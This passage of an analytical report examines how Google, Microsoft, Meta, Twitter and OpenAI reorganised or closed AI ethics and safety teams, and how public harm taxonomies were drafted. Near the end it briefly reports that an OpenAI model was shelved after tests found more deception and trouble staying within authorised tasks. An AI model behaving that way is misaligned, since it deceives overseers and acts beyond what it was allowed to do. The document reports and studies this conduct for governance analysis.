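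The Lemonaid committee also told sales staff that Google Cloud hoped to develop credit products once research on unfair bias had advanced enough. This fits Metcalf, Moss and boyd's argument, since the committee treated discrimination as a problem that engineers would eventually fix. The ruling on emotions fits less well, because a more accurate model wouldn't settle what a smile means everywhere.

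### The "Stochastic Parrots" paper

Later that year Google's managers and researchers fought over which harms the researchers could describe in public. Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell led the Ethical AI team, which published research on bias and related problems. They wrote *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* with Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, and other colleagues. The paper, published in March 2021, is about whether language models can be too big.

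The paper identifies several harms. Training large models takes a lot of energy, and people who suffer from climate change may speak languages the models barely support. Text from the web overrepresents the people who post most, such as young men in rich countries. Filters that delete pages containing listed obscenities can also delete writing by gay and transgender people who use some of those words about themselves. The datasets are too large to document properly.

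Another harm is that readers may assume somebody meant what a system's fluent text says. The paper's title refers to a system that combines pieces of language according to probability, without understanding them. In 2017 Israeli police arrested a Palestinian man after translation software turned his "good morning" into "attack them".

Google used large language models in its search engine, so these claims concerned a technology on which its main business increasingly depended.

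Google and Gebru disagree about what happened next. Gebru said a manager told her in November 2020 to withdraw the paper or remove Google employees' names from it. She asked who had reviewed it and how they had decided, and offered to discuss a leaving date if Google would not meet her conditions. She also wrote to an internal group for women, criticising Google's diversity efforts and its treatment of the paper. Google then cut off her access while she was on holiday, and she says it fired her.

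Jeff Dean, the head of Google's AI research, told staff that the authors had submitted the paper for internal review a day before the conference deadline, although reviewers needed two weeks. He wrote that it "didn't meet our bar for publication" because it ignored newer research on making models more efficient and less biased. In his account, Gebru set conditions for staying and Google accepted her resignation. Her manager wrote that Google was making it effective immediately because of her email to the group.

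Google had a legitimate interest in the accuracy of papers that carried its name, and recent research on efficiency was relevant to a claim about energy. But missing references are normally a reason to revise a paper, not withdraw it. Nicolas Le Roux, another Google researcher, said that internal reviewers had checked his papers for sensitive material but never for the quality of the literature review. If that was the usual practice, managers held this paper to a different standard.

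The dispute was therefore largely about who had the right to decide what. Gebru's team could study a harm and define it, and academic reviewers could judge the quality of the work, but Google's managers could still decide whether employees published that definition under their own names. Mitchell appeared in the paper's final version as "Shmargaret Shmitchell".

Google's parent company, Alphabet, still allowed research on the subject. A year after Gebru left, Weidinger and colleagues at DeepMind, then a separate laboratory under Alphabet, published a list of harms from language models that included many of the problems raised in the paper Gebru had co-written. By then the uproar over her departure had made it riskier for any part of the company to block such a paper. The DeepMind paper also surveyed the harms broadly instead of asking whether companies should build such large models at all.

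### Sensitive topics and a positive tone

In December 2020 Reuters reported that Google had added another check that year for papers on "sensitive topics". Researchers had to consult legal, policy and public relations staff before working on subjects such as the analysis of faces and feelings, or the classification of people by race, gender or political affiliation. In at least three cases, reviewers had asked authors not to present Google's technology in a negative light.

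One of these papers was about content recommendation systems like YouTube's. A senior manager told the authors to "take great care to strike a positive tone", but not to hide from the real challenges. According to Reuters, the draft mentioned concerns about disinformation, discrimination and political polarisation. The published version said instead that the systems could promote accurate information, fairness and diverse content.

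This is better evidence of interference than the argument over "Stochastic Parrots" because it compares two versions of the same text. The draft described several harms, a manager asked for a more positive tone, and the final paper presented the opposite benefits. The authors may have had other reasons for some of the changes. Three cases are also too few to show how Google treated the hundreds of other papers its researchers publish. Still, anyone reading this paper to learn which harms worried Google's researchers would have got the wrong impression.

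In its 2021 update, Google wrote that it had revised its research review "to increase consistency and transparency" after "a prominent researcher left". It also appointed specialists to review certain sensitive departures. Gebru's departure led to the revised review, but Google's statement doesn't show whether the revision let researchers publish more criticism.

### Mitchell's dismissal and Marian Croak's centre

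Google fired Mitchell on 19 February 2021, after she used an automated script to search her emails for evidence of discrimination against Gebru, according to Tech Brew's *Google Fires Another AI Ethics Leader* (2021). Google said she had broken its code of conduct and security rules by copying confidential documents and other employees' private data out of the company. Mitchell said she had tried to raise concerns about Gebru's treatment and about race and gender inequity at Google. Both accounts could be true, because a company can enforce a valid security rule more readily against a critic. Showing that Google did this would require knowing how it treated other people who moved files in the same way.

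The day before, Google had put its responsible AI teams under one executive, Marian Croak. *Google's A.I. ethics team saga takes another turn* (Grant and Bass, 2021) describes this as an attempt to stabilise groups working on ethics research and products. Mitchell, already locked out of her work account, complained on Twitter that she had learned of the change from the news.

Croak was an experienced engineer and vice president whose new role was to lead what *Google Overhauls Ethical AI Team* calls a centre of expertise. According to The Org, she wanted researchers and engineers to design "the frameworks and the software and the best practices" for responsible systems. She also said she valued both pure and applied research. As a senior engineer, she could probably get product teams to adopt a test more easily than Gebru or Mitchell could. But Widder's interviews suggest that concerns that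 don't fit into software could get less attention.

### Bard

Google moved Responsible Innovation into its Office of Compliance and Integrity in 2022. Google's *2022 AI Principles Progress Update* (2022) describes the aim as "more centralized governance". The office was part of global affairs, which also handled public policy. Moss and Metcalf value compliance because it can make a review compulsory, but consulting Responsible Innovation remained optional for most product teams at Google.

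In early 2023, while trying to catch up with ChatGPT, Google asked employees to test Bard, the chatbot it later renamed Gemini. One employee called it "a pathological liar". Another said its instructions for landing a plane would regularly lead to a crash, and a third thought its scuba diving advice could kill someone. Google released it in March anyway. Bloomberg's report, which Insurance Journal carried as *Google's Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say* (2023), draws on internal documents and accounts from 18 current and former workers.

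According to Bloomberg, managers told ethics staff not to get in the way of generative AI products or try to kill them. Bloomberg also reported that Gennai overruled a risk evaluation that found Bard wasn't ready. 9to5Google notes her reply that it was not solely her decision. She told Bloomberg that she had added to the reviewers' list of risks and passed the analysis to senior leaders, who approved a limited, experimental launch with extra safeguards.

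An anonymous former employee later told Fox Business that Gennai had edited the reviewers' responses before the product went to leadership (*Former Google employee*). This doesn't necessarily confirm the earlier report independently, because the same person could have spoken to Bloomberg. In both accounts, specialists raised serious objections and people above them made the decision. Google's spokesperson said that the company was still investing in the teams that apply its AI Principles, which doesn't explain who could have stopped Bard.

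As with the credit project, the 2023 case came before people who understood the harm. In 2020 Google Cloud's committee voted on the deal itself, and by declining it the company lost one client and a possible future market. In 2023 specialists advised leaders who thought Google's position in search was in danger. Responsible Innovation had moved to compliance between the two decisions, but the competitive pressure and the difference in who had the power to decide explain the results at least as well.

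### Four moves and four reasons

The table lists the moves since 2022 with Google's reason for each one.

| Date | Who moved | New place | Google's reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Responsible Innovation | Office of Compliance and Integrity | More centralised governance |
| January 2024 | About 90% of Responsible Innovation | Trust and safety | To strengthen the work and extend it across the company |
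| April 2024 | Responsible AI teams in Google Research | Google DeepMind | To be closer to where Google builds its models |
| August 2026, taking effect in September | About 90 responsibility staff in DeepMind | Global affairs | To bring responsibility teams closer together |

Gennai had left abruptly before the January 2024 split, and Sara Tangdall, the lead specialist on AI Principles ethics, had also left. BTW Media's figures imply that about three people stayed in Responsible Innovation and 27 moved to trust and safety. No layoffs were reported. Employees worried about who would carry out the reviews, and Google's spokesman Brian Gabriel declined to give details.

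Google transferred most of the team, so calling this a disbandment would go too far. Whether the team's work moved too depends on what happened to the reviews. Abbott's theory predicts that a team used to fighting abuse would define harm differently from an ethics team and would concentrate on bad content and bad users.

Google's *Progress Report* (2026) gives this prediction some support. Its foreword is by the vice president for trust and safety, and the report describes content policies on child safety, dangerous content, sexual content and medical information. In 2025, a specialist team completed more than 350 exercises in which staff tried to make the systems misbehave. But changes in Google's products may also explain the focus on content, since a chatbot needs rules about what it says, while a tool for rating borrowers mainly raises questions about who gets a loan. Google had also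 rewritten its AI Principles in 2025. The report mentions research on users' mental well-being and their relationships with AI, so the company doesn't treat abusive content as the only kind of harm.

When Google merged its Brain laboratory with DeepMind in April 2023, it left responsible AI work in Google Research, according to Fortune (2023). Google partly reversed that choice in April 2024, when its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, moved the responsible AI teams to DeepMind. Pichai wrote in *Building for our AI future* that the changes would create "clearer responsibility and accountability at every level". Google had recently paused Gemini's ability to generate images of people, after it produced historically inaccurate pictures that sometimes replaced white people with people of other races. Fox Business' *Google consolidates AI-focused DeepMind, Research teams* reports the pause and the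 move together, though that doesn't establish that the pictures caused the move.

In 2026 the company moved people in the opposite direction. On 5 August, Pichai and Hassabis (2026) announced changes at Google DeepMind in *The next chapter of our AI momentum*. Later that month the *Wall Street Journal* saw an internal email transferring a team of about 90 people to global affairs. The team tests Google's models for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. It also studies the psychological effects of chatbots, so it is one of the groups most likely to notice a companion chatbot that begs its user to stay.

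Staff told managers that the move would weaken their independence and limit what they could see of the Gemini teams' work. Some asked to join research groups that were staying in DeepMind, but managers refused, according to Drecksler (2026), *Google moves DeepMind’s 90-person AI responsibility team*. DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026) also reports concern that the team would be less able to spot cybersecurity threats in new models. Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety* reports similar concerns. Google replied that responsibility teams working more closely together could better shape safety across its models and products.

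Google's reasons are all plausible, but the last two conflict. In 2024 it thought that responsibility staff should be near the people building models, and in 2026 that they should be near each other. Priorities can change in two years, especially when AI appears in every product, but an outsider would still need to know what went wrong with the 2024 arrangement, which Google's public explanation doesn't cover.

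The new arrangement partly follows earlier ones. By January 2024, Responsible Innovation and trust and safety already belonged to global affairs. At DeepMind, one executive, Tom Lue, was responsible for both policy and safety governance, and his teams dealt with legal matters, public policy and frontier AI safety, according to Stanford's *Tom Lue*. It seems new, however, to move such a large group of testers and researchers out of the laboratory that builds the models.

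### Who approves a launch in 2026

Google's February 2026 report describes separate reviews for models and for the applications built on them. DeepMind's Launch Review forum approves the release of a new model. Applications go through software that manages launches, central reviews by risk experts, and forums for particular kinds of product. Above these is the AGI Futures Council, made up of senior managers and members of the board of Alphabet, Google's parent company. It advises on the long-term risks and benefits of artificial general intelligence (AI with broadly human-level abilities), but the report describes no role for it in approving individual launches.

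This looks stronger than the voluntary reviews of 2023, since a model now needs the forum's approval. Google also published its reasons for considering Gemini 3 safe to release, and had outside groups such as Apollo Research assess the model. But the report's description of the forum omits its members, how they settle disagreements, and the number of refusals or delays. The description would fit a forum of product leaders that approves every model on schedule, or one that includes independent specialists and holds some models back.

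The report also came out before the transfer to global affairs. Because of the transfer, some of the people who test models for severe risks will work in a different organisation from the forum that approves those models. This may not matter much if they have a seat on the forum, but if they only send it a written result, they could lose the informal contact through which researchers often learn about a problem early.

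### Did placement change a decision?

The best argument for placing responsibility teams near researchers is the case of harmful manipulation, which Google DeepMind added to its list of severe risks in September 2025. In its report, Google credits its own research on how generative AI manipulates people, so a harm that researchers had studied became one the company tests for before release. But the paper it cites dates from April 2024, the month the responsible AI teams moved to Google DeepMind, so the move can't have produced the paper. The EU's code of practice may also have prompted the addition. The "Stochastic Parrots" dispute shows that researchers inside a laboratory can lose control of their definitions of harm when those definitions embarrass the company.

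Bard is the main case for judging the team's influence after it moved to compliance, and the move evidently didn't give it the power to stop that launch. The team may have influenced lesser-known products among the 500 it reviewed in 2023. Google presumably has records of those reviews, but it has published only the total, not what changed as a result.

It is too early to judge the move toward lobbying. The danger is that policy staff might have to argue against a law on emotional dependence while colleagues in the same organisation are measuring that dependence. A softened finding or a cancelled study would be evidence that this conflict had affected the research, but neither has come to light. Policy staff also know which harms legislators are about to regulate, so they could help the team get a warning taken seriously.

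So none of the known decisions can be traced to a change in a team's position. Google could make it possible to tell whether such changes affect decisions by publishing how many releases its launch forum delayed or altered in the year before and the year after September 2026, and which team raised each objection.

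## Closures, transfers and dismissals at other companies

Google mostly transferred its responsibility staff rather than laying them off. Twitter, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI have laid off staff, broken up teams, or declined to rebuild teams after their leaders resigned. Headline writers call nearly all of these changes disbandment, although what happened to the staff often differed from what happened to their work.

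| Team | Date and size | Staff and duties | Company's reason | Harm categories afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta, Responsible Innovation | September 2022; about two dozen | Split up; Meta expected most to do similar work elsewhere but guaranteed no jobs | The work would continue in other teams | No public list to compare |
| Twitter, machine learning ethics | November 2022; size unclear | Laid off, except for one person | Company-wide cuts | A ban on misgendering went in 2023, from a policy the team didn't run |
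| Microsoft, Ethics and Society | March 2023; about 30 in 2020, about 7 at the end | Most moved in 2022 and the rest lost their jobs; a separate office kept the company's AI rules | Specialists belonged in product teams | No known removals; new rules by 2026 |
| Meta, Responsible AI | November 2023; size unclear | Most moved to the generative AI group, others to AI infrastructure | Closer to the products | No earlier version of the leaked chatbot rules to compare |
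| OpenAI, Superalignment | May 2024; size unclear | Both leaders resigned; others joined different research groups | Closer integration with research | Persuasion dropped 11 months later, with no known link |
| OpenAI, AGI Readiness | October 2024; size unclear | Leader resigned; economic research went to the chief economist | No detailed reason | Persuasion dropped six months later, with no known link |
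| OpenAI, Mission Alignment | February 2026; six or seven | Reassigned; leader became "chief futurist" | Routine reorganisation | None known |
| OpenAI, Preparedness | July 2026, disputed; size unclear | Work divided by subject among senior staff | Closer integration with model development | None known by September 2026 |

Outsiders can't trace the removal of any harm category to the loss of one of these teams. The closest case is Twitter, which dropped an explicit ban on deliberately misgendering transgender people from its hateful conduct rules in April 2023, five months after the layoffs. But those rules governed users' posts, while the ethics team had studied Twitter's own algorithms. A better explanation is that Elon Musk, who had bought the company a week before the layoffs, wanted looser rules on speech.

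### What the closed teams had changed

Twitter's team had affected at least one product. In 2020 users complained that the software that cropped photographs for previews favoured white faces. The team tested it and found modest differences in favour of white people over Black people and of women over men. In 2021 the team concluded that people should choose their own crops, and Twitter largely stopped using the software. Twitter might have dropped it anyway, since the complaints came first, but the team measured the harm and proposed a remedy.

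Microsoft's Ethics and Society team had a less certain success with Bing Image Creator, which makes pictures from written requests. The journalists Zoë Schiffer and Casey Newton reported in March 2023 that the team had warned in a memo that the tool could hurt artists by imitating their work, and had suggested blocking the names of living artists. Employees said Microsoft began testing the product in several countries without adopting the suggestion. Microsoft said it had modified the tool to address the memo's concerns. Both accounts could be true if Microsoft made a weaker change than the one the team suggested.

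Schiffer and Newton also obtained a recording of an earlier meeting in which John Montgomery, a vice president, explained why most of the team was moving. He described very strong pressure from the chief executive and the chief technology officer to get OpenAI's latest models to customers quickly. His account suggests that the timing had more to do with the race to release models than with any finding about how ethics teams work best, though it doesn't contradict Microsoft's public argument that specialists are more useful inside product teams.

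### OpenAI before the 2026 reorganisation

OpenAI set up its Superalignment team in July 2023 to work out how people could control AI systems more capable than themselves. It promised the team a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then. Ten months later, the team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote that safety culture had "taken a backseat to shiny products" (Goldman and Kahn, 2024, *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*).

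Other researchers left around the same time. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had resigned from OpenAI earlier in 2024, estimated that the number of staff working mainly on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI) had fallen from about 30 to about 16. He told Fortune (2024) that these staff were being "increasingly marginalized", and objected to the influence of the company's lobbying staff over what researchers published. The estimate depends on his view of who counted as safety staff. OpenAI did not respond to the magazine's request for comment and has published no figure of its own.

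Miles Brundage led AGI Readiness, a team that advised OpenAI on whether the company and the world were prepared for artificial general intelligence (AGI). He left in October 2024, partly to publish more freely. Fortune (2024) connected this with chief executive Sam Altman's earlier rebuke of Helen Toner, then a board member, for co-writing a safety paper that implicitly criticised the company. As at Google, specialists who studied a risk could still be overruled on what to say about it publicly.

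OpenAI's Mission Alignment team lasted 16 months. OpenAI had described the team's purpose as keeping AI systems "safe, trustworthy, and consistently aligned with human values" (Ropek, 2026, *OpenAI disbands mission alignment team*). When it disbanded the team, the company gave the members other jobs and made their leader, Joshua Achiam, its chief futurist. Achiam announced in July 2026 that he was leaving.

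### Safety becomes part of research

That same week Johannes Heidecke, who had run safety systems since 2024, told colleagues that he was leaving too. OpenAI had just reorganised the work he led. *OpenAI’s Head of Safety Is Leaving the Company* (Zeff, 2026) describes a memo in which Mark Chen, the chief research officer, put the safety teams under Mia Glaese, who became vice president of research and safety. Saachi Jain became interim head of safety systems, reporting to Glaese.

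Chen wrote that OpenAI was training models faster and releasing them more often, which had made safety work harder to coordinate than ever. In a public statement, he said integration would give safety "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models and launches. OpenAI could show whether it had kept this promise by publishing when safety staff first saw each model.

Critics quoted in TNW's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again* argued that a safety team has less power to delay a product when it reports to research. The objection has some force, because a research executive who wants to release a model can now settle a disagreement before anyone outside research hears about it. But Glaese was already head of alignment, so the safety teams now reported to a specialist in part of their work. The Safety Advisory Group also kept its formal right to make recommendations about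 releases.

### Did OpenAI disband the Preparedness team?

In August 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said that the company needed "more robust" safeguards and that the restructuring would bring research, safety, security and model development closer together, according to CTech's *OpenAI disbands team tasked with preparing for catastrophic AI risks*.

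An OpenAI spokesperson denied the report, telling the technology site TNW, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team." The spokesperson said the leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all reported to Jain. TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) points out that the newspaper had described much the same division of duties and did not withdraw its story. The former head of the team, Dylan Scandinaro, stayed at OpenAI to study AI systems that improve themselves.

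The two sides agree about most of what happened to the work but disagree about whether the specialists still form a team. That would require more than a shared superior, such as a common budget, joint meetings or one person responsible for the overall assessment. OpenAI hasn't published enough about the new arrangement for outsiders to confirm whether the team survived. The safest description is that the company divided the team's duties and moved its leader.

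The three areas in OpenAI's statement match the three tracked categories in its Preparedness Framework almost exactly. If each specialist now covers one category, no one may be clearly responsible for dangers outside the list. The old team was once responsible for finding such dangers, although OpenAI weakened that duty in 2025. Bowker and Star's theory would predict this difficulty, since a list of harms that started as a guide to the work has become how the company divides its staff. A cybersecurity specialist could still notice a new kind of psychological harm, but would have little reason to look for one.

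It is also unclear whether anyone inherited Scandinaro's right to propose changes to the list of risks in OpenAI's legal framework. If nobody did, specialists have lost one of the few ways they could add a category to it.

TNW notes that in early August, days after the reported breakup, OpenAI slowed work on Astra because of the model's cybersecurity abilities. The team existed to inform this kind of decision. The team may have finished the relevant tests before July, or the reorganised staff may have done them, and OpenAI hasn't disclosed who made the decision. The slowdown is therefore not evidence that the old team was unnecessary or that the new arrangement works.

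### The head of ethics leaves

Chloé Bakalar joined OpenAI as AI ethics lead in August 2025 and left in July 2026 without a public announcement. A person familiar with the job told the Financial Times that Bakalar had been the only dedicated ethicist there and had no replacement (*OpenAI’s head of ethics leaves start-up less than a year after joining*). Bakalar worked mainly on ethical approaches to developing models, how people interact with AI, and the debate over machine consciousness.

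OpenAI replied that ethics "doesn't live with one owner or team" and that several research teams deal with it. Bakalar had also recently said at a conference that no AI developer should rely on one person as its "moral centre", but Bakalar's job at the time was to lead the ethics work. Shared responsibility can mean that every team has time and training for ethical questions, or that each team assumes another is handling them. Some of the product managers Smith and colleagues interviewed made that assumption.

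Two months after Bakalar arrived, OpenAI added emotional reliance, a subject close to one of her own, to its safety tests. Nothing published connects her with the decision. Someone could cite the timing to argue that ethicists are influential, just as a critic could cite her departure to argue the opposite, but neither is strong evidence.

### A policy executive and adult content

In January 2026 OpenAI fired Ryan Beiermeister, its vice president of product policy. According to Landymore, in *OpenAI Fires Top Safety Exec Who Opposed ChatGPT’s “Adult Mode”*, Beiermeister had opposed the company's decision to allow adult and sexual content in ChatGPT, a plan known as adult mode. Both Landymore's article and Ropek's (2026), *OpenAI policy exec who opposed chatbot’s “adult mode” reportedly fired*, rely on reporting by the *Wall Street Journal*.

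OpenAI said it dismissed Beiermeister for discriminating against a male colleague because of his sex. She told the newspaper that the allegation was "absolutely false". The reports establish that she opposed the plan and that the company later dismissed her. Showing that her opposition caused the dismissal would require the original complaint, the evidence from the investigation, and some idea of how OpenAI treated other managers accused of similar conduct. None of that is public, so it would be unfair to treat the complaint as either invented or proven.

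The case is more useful as evidence about who has the authority to decide. As vice president of product policy, she was one of the people most likely to shape a policy on sexual content, but her opposition apparently hadn't changed the company's decision by the time she left.

### The October dismissals

Nine months later OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. According to Chan (2026), *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, the company said an investigation had found that they "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", and called this a breach of trust. It said the dismissals had nothing to do with safety concerns or speaking out, but didn't describe the information or the policies.

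The researchers gave a different account. Korbak had been the technical contact for METR, which OpenAI brought in to investigate the attack on Hugging Face. He said that talking to METR was his job, and that he was told the problem was how he did it. Balesni was working with other companies on preserving people's ability to monitor what AI models do. The three wrote that he had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. Balesni believes OpenAI fired the three for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests.

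Korbak, Wang and Balesni set out their case in a letter to OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, Safety Advisory Group and Mission Advisory Council. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, they denied leaking information to a news outlet and described a company where staff had been free to disagree, citing as an example a petition about the pace of AI development that 394 employees had signed. They feared that the dismissals would frighten former colleagues into silence.

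The two accounts could both be true, since OpenAI referred to its policies, while the researchers wrote that they had acted within "the working norms of the time". A company can have a strict written rule about confidential information while its researchers regularly share material with outside experts. If OpenAI started enforcing the written rule without warning, the researchers could have broken it while doing what their managers expected. Such a gap between rule and practice would be decoupling in Meyer and Rowan's sense, and it would leave staff unsure which standard applied to them. But the researchers may instead have shared something that any employee would have known not to share.

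Checking either account would require the text of the policies, the messages to METR, and evidence of how OpenAI treated others who shared similar material. OpenAI's public statement and the internal memo reported by Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, do not show which account is correct. The researchers can't publish the disputed material to defend themselves without risking another breach.

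OpenAI had been in a similar dispute before. In 2024 it fired Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, who had both worked on safety, for allegedly leaking confidential information, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI fires two AI safety researchers for alleged leaks*. Aschenbrenner later said that HR had given him a warning for sending the board a memo about weak security, an account Zvi discusses in *OpenAI #8*. Five dismissals over information don't prove that OpenAI uses confidentiality rules against critics. Safety researchers need access to sensitive results and often work with outsiders, so even an impartial company would probably catch more of them breaking such rules than, say, its sales staff.

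NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that the researchers also worried that OpenAI was retreating from a recent safety commitment, which the company denied. In their letter, they had urged OpenAI to keep its promise to let in outside safety monitors. The following month, four outside organisations began assessments inside OpenAI, so it has at least started to keep that promise. It is harder to find out whether employees now speak to those assessors as freely as Korbak spoke to METR.

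### The model that OpenAI held back

Days before the dismissals, OpenAI's safety staff had won an unusually public victory. On 28 September Reuters reported, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. Jain said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The *Journal* reported that the model showed more deception and had more trouble staying within authorised tasks.

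This comes closer to passing the test for influence than anything else in OpenAI's recent history. The company planned to release the model, got a bad result in its own tests, and did not release it. The head of safety publicly gave that result as the reason, which would have been awkward if the real cause were something else.

OpenAI also had commercial reasons to wait. It was under intense scrutiny after the Hugging Face attack and was preparing to sell shares to the public, so another incident would have been expensive. A model that acts outside its authorised tasks is also a worse product. In November OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, so it gave up only about a month of sales. The case would be stronger evidence of safety staff's influence if they had stopped a model that customers liked and that had no capable replacement on the way.

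OpenAI seems to have stopped the release over deception, although its best-known list of harms, the Preparedness Framework, doesn't track deception or treat it as a reason to stop a release. Practice here was stricter than the written policy, whereas theories of decoupling predict that it will be weaker.

### Are specialists more use inside product teams?

Microsoft, Meta, Google and OpenAI have each defended a closure or transfer by arguing that specialists should work beside the people who build the technology. The interviews with ethics staff support this argument, because staff often learned about products too late. TNW adds that a central risk team can become a place where people file warnings and nobody acts on them.

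The disagreement over whether ethics teams should be independent or embedded is older than the recent closures. In interviews with VentureBeat after Google dismissed them, Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell both saw value in each arrangement. Gebru wanted researchers who could criticise the company openly, but warned that a company can point to an independent team as proof of its concern while ignoring what the team finds. Mitchell called the choice "one of the fundamental tensions" in putting AI ethics into practice.

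Two companies described in the same article tried to combine the approaches. Salesforce moved its Office of Ethical and Humane Use into its product organisation, and the office's staff asked product teams whether a feature should exist. A smaller group within the office concentrated on research and reducing bias. Sony had one team for research and another at headquarters that assessed AI products from across the business. Product teams were required to submit information for these assessments. Alice Xiang, who led the effort, said the assessment started before anyone had written code. These descriptions came from the leaders of the programmes, which were still new, and included no figures on how many products changed.

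The companion chatbot that begs its user to stay shows the trade-off between putting a specialist on the product team and putting a reviewer in a central office. The specialist might see the line in an early draft and get it removed quickly, without a report. But if the specialist's manager has a target for how long people spend with the chatbot, and also decides on promotions, the specialist has a reason to let the line pass. The central reviewer can object without annoying the person who sets their pay, but may not see the line until a voice actor has recorded it and the marketing team has shown it to customers, when removing it will cost money.

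Meta provides a rough test of whether working close to product teams is enough to give specialists influence. It moved most of its Responsible AI staff into the generative AI group in November 2023. According to the New Mexico documents, that group's leaders refused parental controls a few months later. The specialists' presence did not prevent that decision, but many of them were experts on bias rather than child safety, and the messages don't show whether any of them took part in the argument.

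OpenAI stopped GPT-6.1 Astra less than three months after merging safety and research, which is evidence in favour of integrating them. But the Hugging Face attack happened in the same period and would have made OpenAI more cautious under any structure. Nobody knows whether the company would also have stopped the model under the old structure.

In most of these cases, as with Google's credit project and Bard, the ethics staff's authority explains the outcome better than their place in the company does. Microsoft's ethics team was central and apparently couldn't impose its preferred remedy on Image Creator. The argument for embedding specialists in product teams is strongest when the company also keeps a mandatory review and has someone outside the product team set their pay. If a company removes the central team and only moves specialists closer to the product, they get better information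 but lose what little formal power they had.

A company could test the argument by counting the decisions that changed after a specialist objected, and comparing the results for embedded and central specialists with the same decision rights. Microsoft's records of its sensitive-use reviews probably already contain much of this information.

### What reaches the public

News coverage of these teams leans heavily towards closures and resignations. A departing executive usually posts a message, and a reporter can confirm a layoff with a few phone calls. A specialist who gets a line removed in the first week of a project produces nothing to announce or report. The coverage makes embedded staff look less effective than they are, because their successes tend to happen in small conversations, whereas central teams at least leave memos.

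Former employees may also be unable to explain what they saw. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They said that broad confidentiality agreements prevented them from raising concerns outside their companies. They also pointed out that whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report illegal acts, while many of the risks that worried them weren't yet regulated. Harms that neither the law nor the company recognizes are therefore among the hardest to report safely.

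OpenAI responded that it welcomed rigorous debate and had an anonymous "integrity hotline", according to Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024). It had recently stopped holding departing staff to agreements that forbade them to criticise it, after the agreements became public. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* criticised the signatories for giving few details of the recklessness they alleged. Their confidentiality agreements could explain the lack of detail, but readers still had no specific decision to check.

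Nobody has a complete count of ethics and safety teams, so nobody can calculate what share of them close. Even counts of OpenAI's closures vary. In August 2026 TNW counted Preparedness as the third safety structure the company had taken apart, leaving out Mission Alignment, which TNW had included in its list a month earlier. A proper study would follow every such team that existed at, say, the beginning of 2022, including those that grew without making the news.

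Departures of safety staff also need to be compared with departures from the rest of the company. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) describes a "spate" of exits from OpenAI's safety and alignment teams alongside those of commercial executives. Business Insider counted 12 executives who left the company between January and mid-August 2026, including its chief revenue officer and its former chief operating officer. Safety staff may have been leaving at a higher rate than other employees, but OpenAI hasn't released the department turnover figures needed to show that.

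## Harm categories drafted in public

Most of the disputes described so far happened inside companies, and outsiders learned of them from leaks, interviews or court records. Twice, companies negotiated categories of harm with outsiders in groups that published their drafts. MLCommons, a consortium of companies and academics that tests AI systems, wrote a list of hazards for a safety benchmark. Thirteen experts appointed by the European Commission wrote a list of severe risks for the EU's code of practice on general-purpose AI, meaning models that can do many kinds of task. Both groups considered discrimination, but neither made it a named category in its final list.

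### How MLCommons chose its hazards

MLCommons, known for measuring the speed of AI systems, set up a safety group at the end of 2023. *Introducing v0.5 of the AI Safety Benchmark from MLCommons* (Vidgen, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) describes the group's pilot test. Its authors include academics, people from non-profit groups, and staff of Google, Meta, Microsoft, NVIDIA and Intel. A few of them wrote most of the hazard list over 10 weeks, with comments from the group's weekly meetings. They interviewed 12 civil society experts from outside the group and read more than 25 existing taxonomies and more than 10 sets of industry moderation guidelines.

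To be included, a hazard had to result in harm that was widely recognised around the world as illegal, or that posed an especially high risk to society or to individuals. The group chose 13 hazards but wrote tests for only seven: violent crimes, non-violent crimes, sex-related crimes, child sexual exploitation, weapons of mass destruction, suicide and self-harm, and hate. It postponed specialised advice, privacy, intellectual property, elections, defamation and sexual content because of "feasibility constraints".

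When the group compared its list with 17 others, four covered all of its categories and seven more lacked only one. This overlap could mean that the field broadly agrees about these hazards, or that the group wrote a similar list because it had just read 25 taxonomies.

The full benchmark, AILuminate, followed in December 2024. It has 12 categories, because the group brought back all six postponed hazards and merged elections into specialised advice. *AILuminate* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) reports that the group was open to everyone but consisted mainly of researchers and engineers, and that it chose hazards by consensus. The paper lists the lack of a public comment period as a limitation.

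The group left out environmental damage as "untestable", and also bias, which it is studying separately. To make bias easier to measure, the researchers narrowed it to stereotypes about men and women in English-speaking American settings. They give a model pairs of prompts that differ only in gender, such as one about a girl who likes ballet and one about a boy who likes ballet, and compare how positive the replies are. The test could detect some representational harm, but it wouldn't show whether a model rejects qualified women for jobs.

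Peter Mattson, the president of MLCommons, told AIwire (*Shining a Light on AI Risks*, 2024) that the benchmark was about "product safety" and was "near-term, practical, business value oriented". That is a sensible aim for a voluntary test, but it also explains why it would be hard to add a harm to the list if there were no obvious prompt and reply to test.

Emotional reliance is one such harm. The pilot's definition of self-harm excluded mental health problems unrelated to suicide, self-harm or eating disorders. AILuminate scores single replies to single prompts, so it couldn't detect a pattern such as a companion chatbot's nightly messages begging its user to stay.

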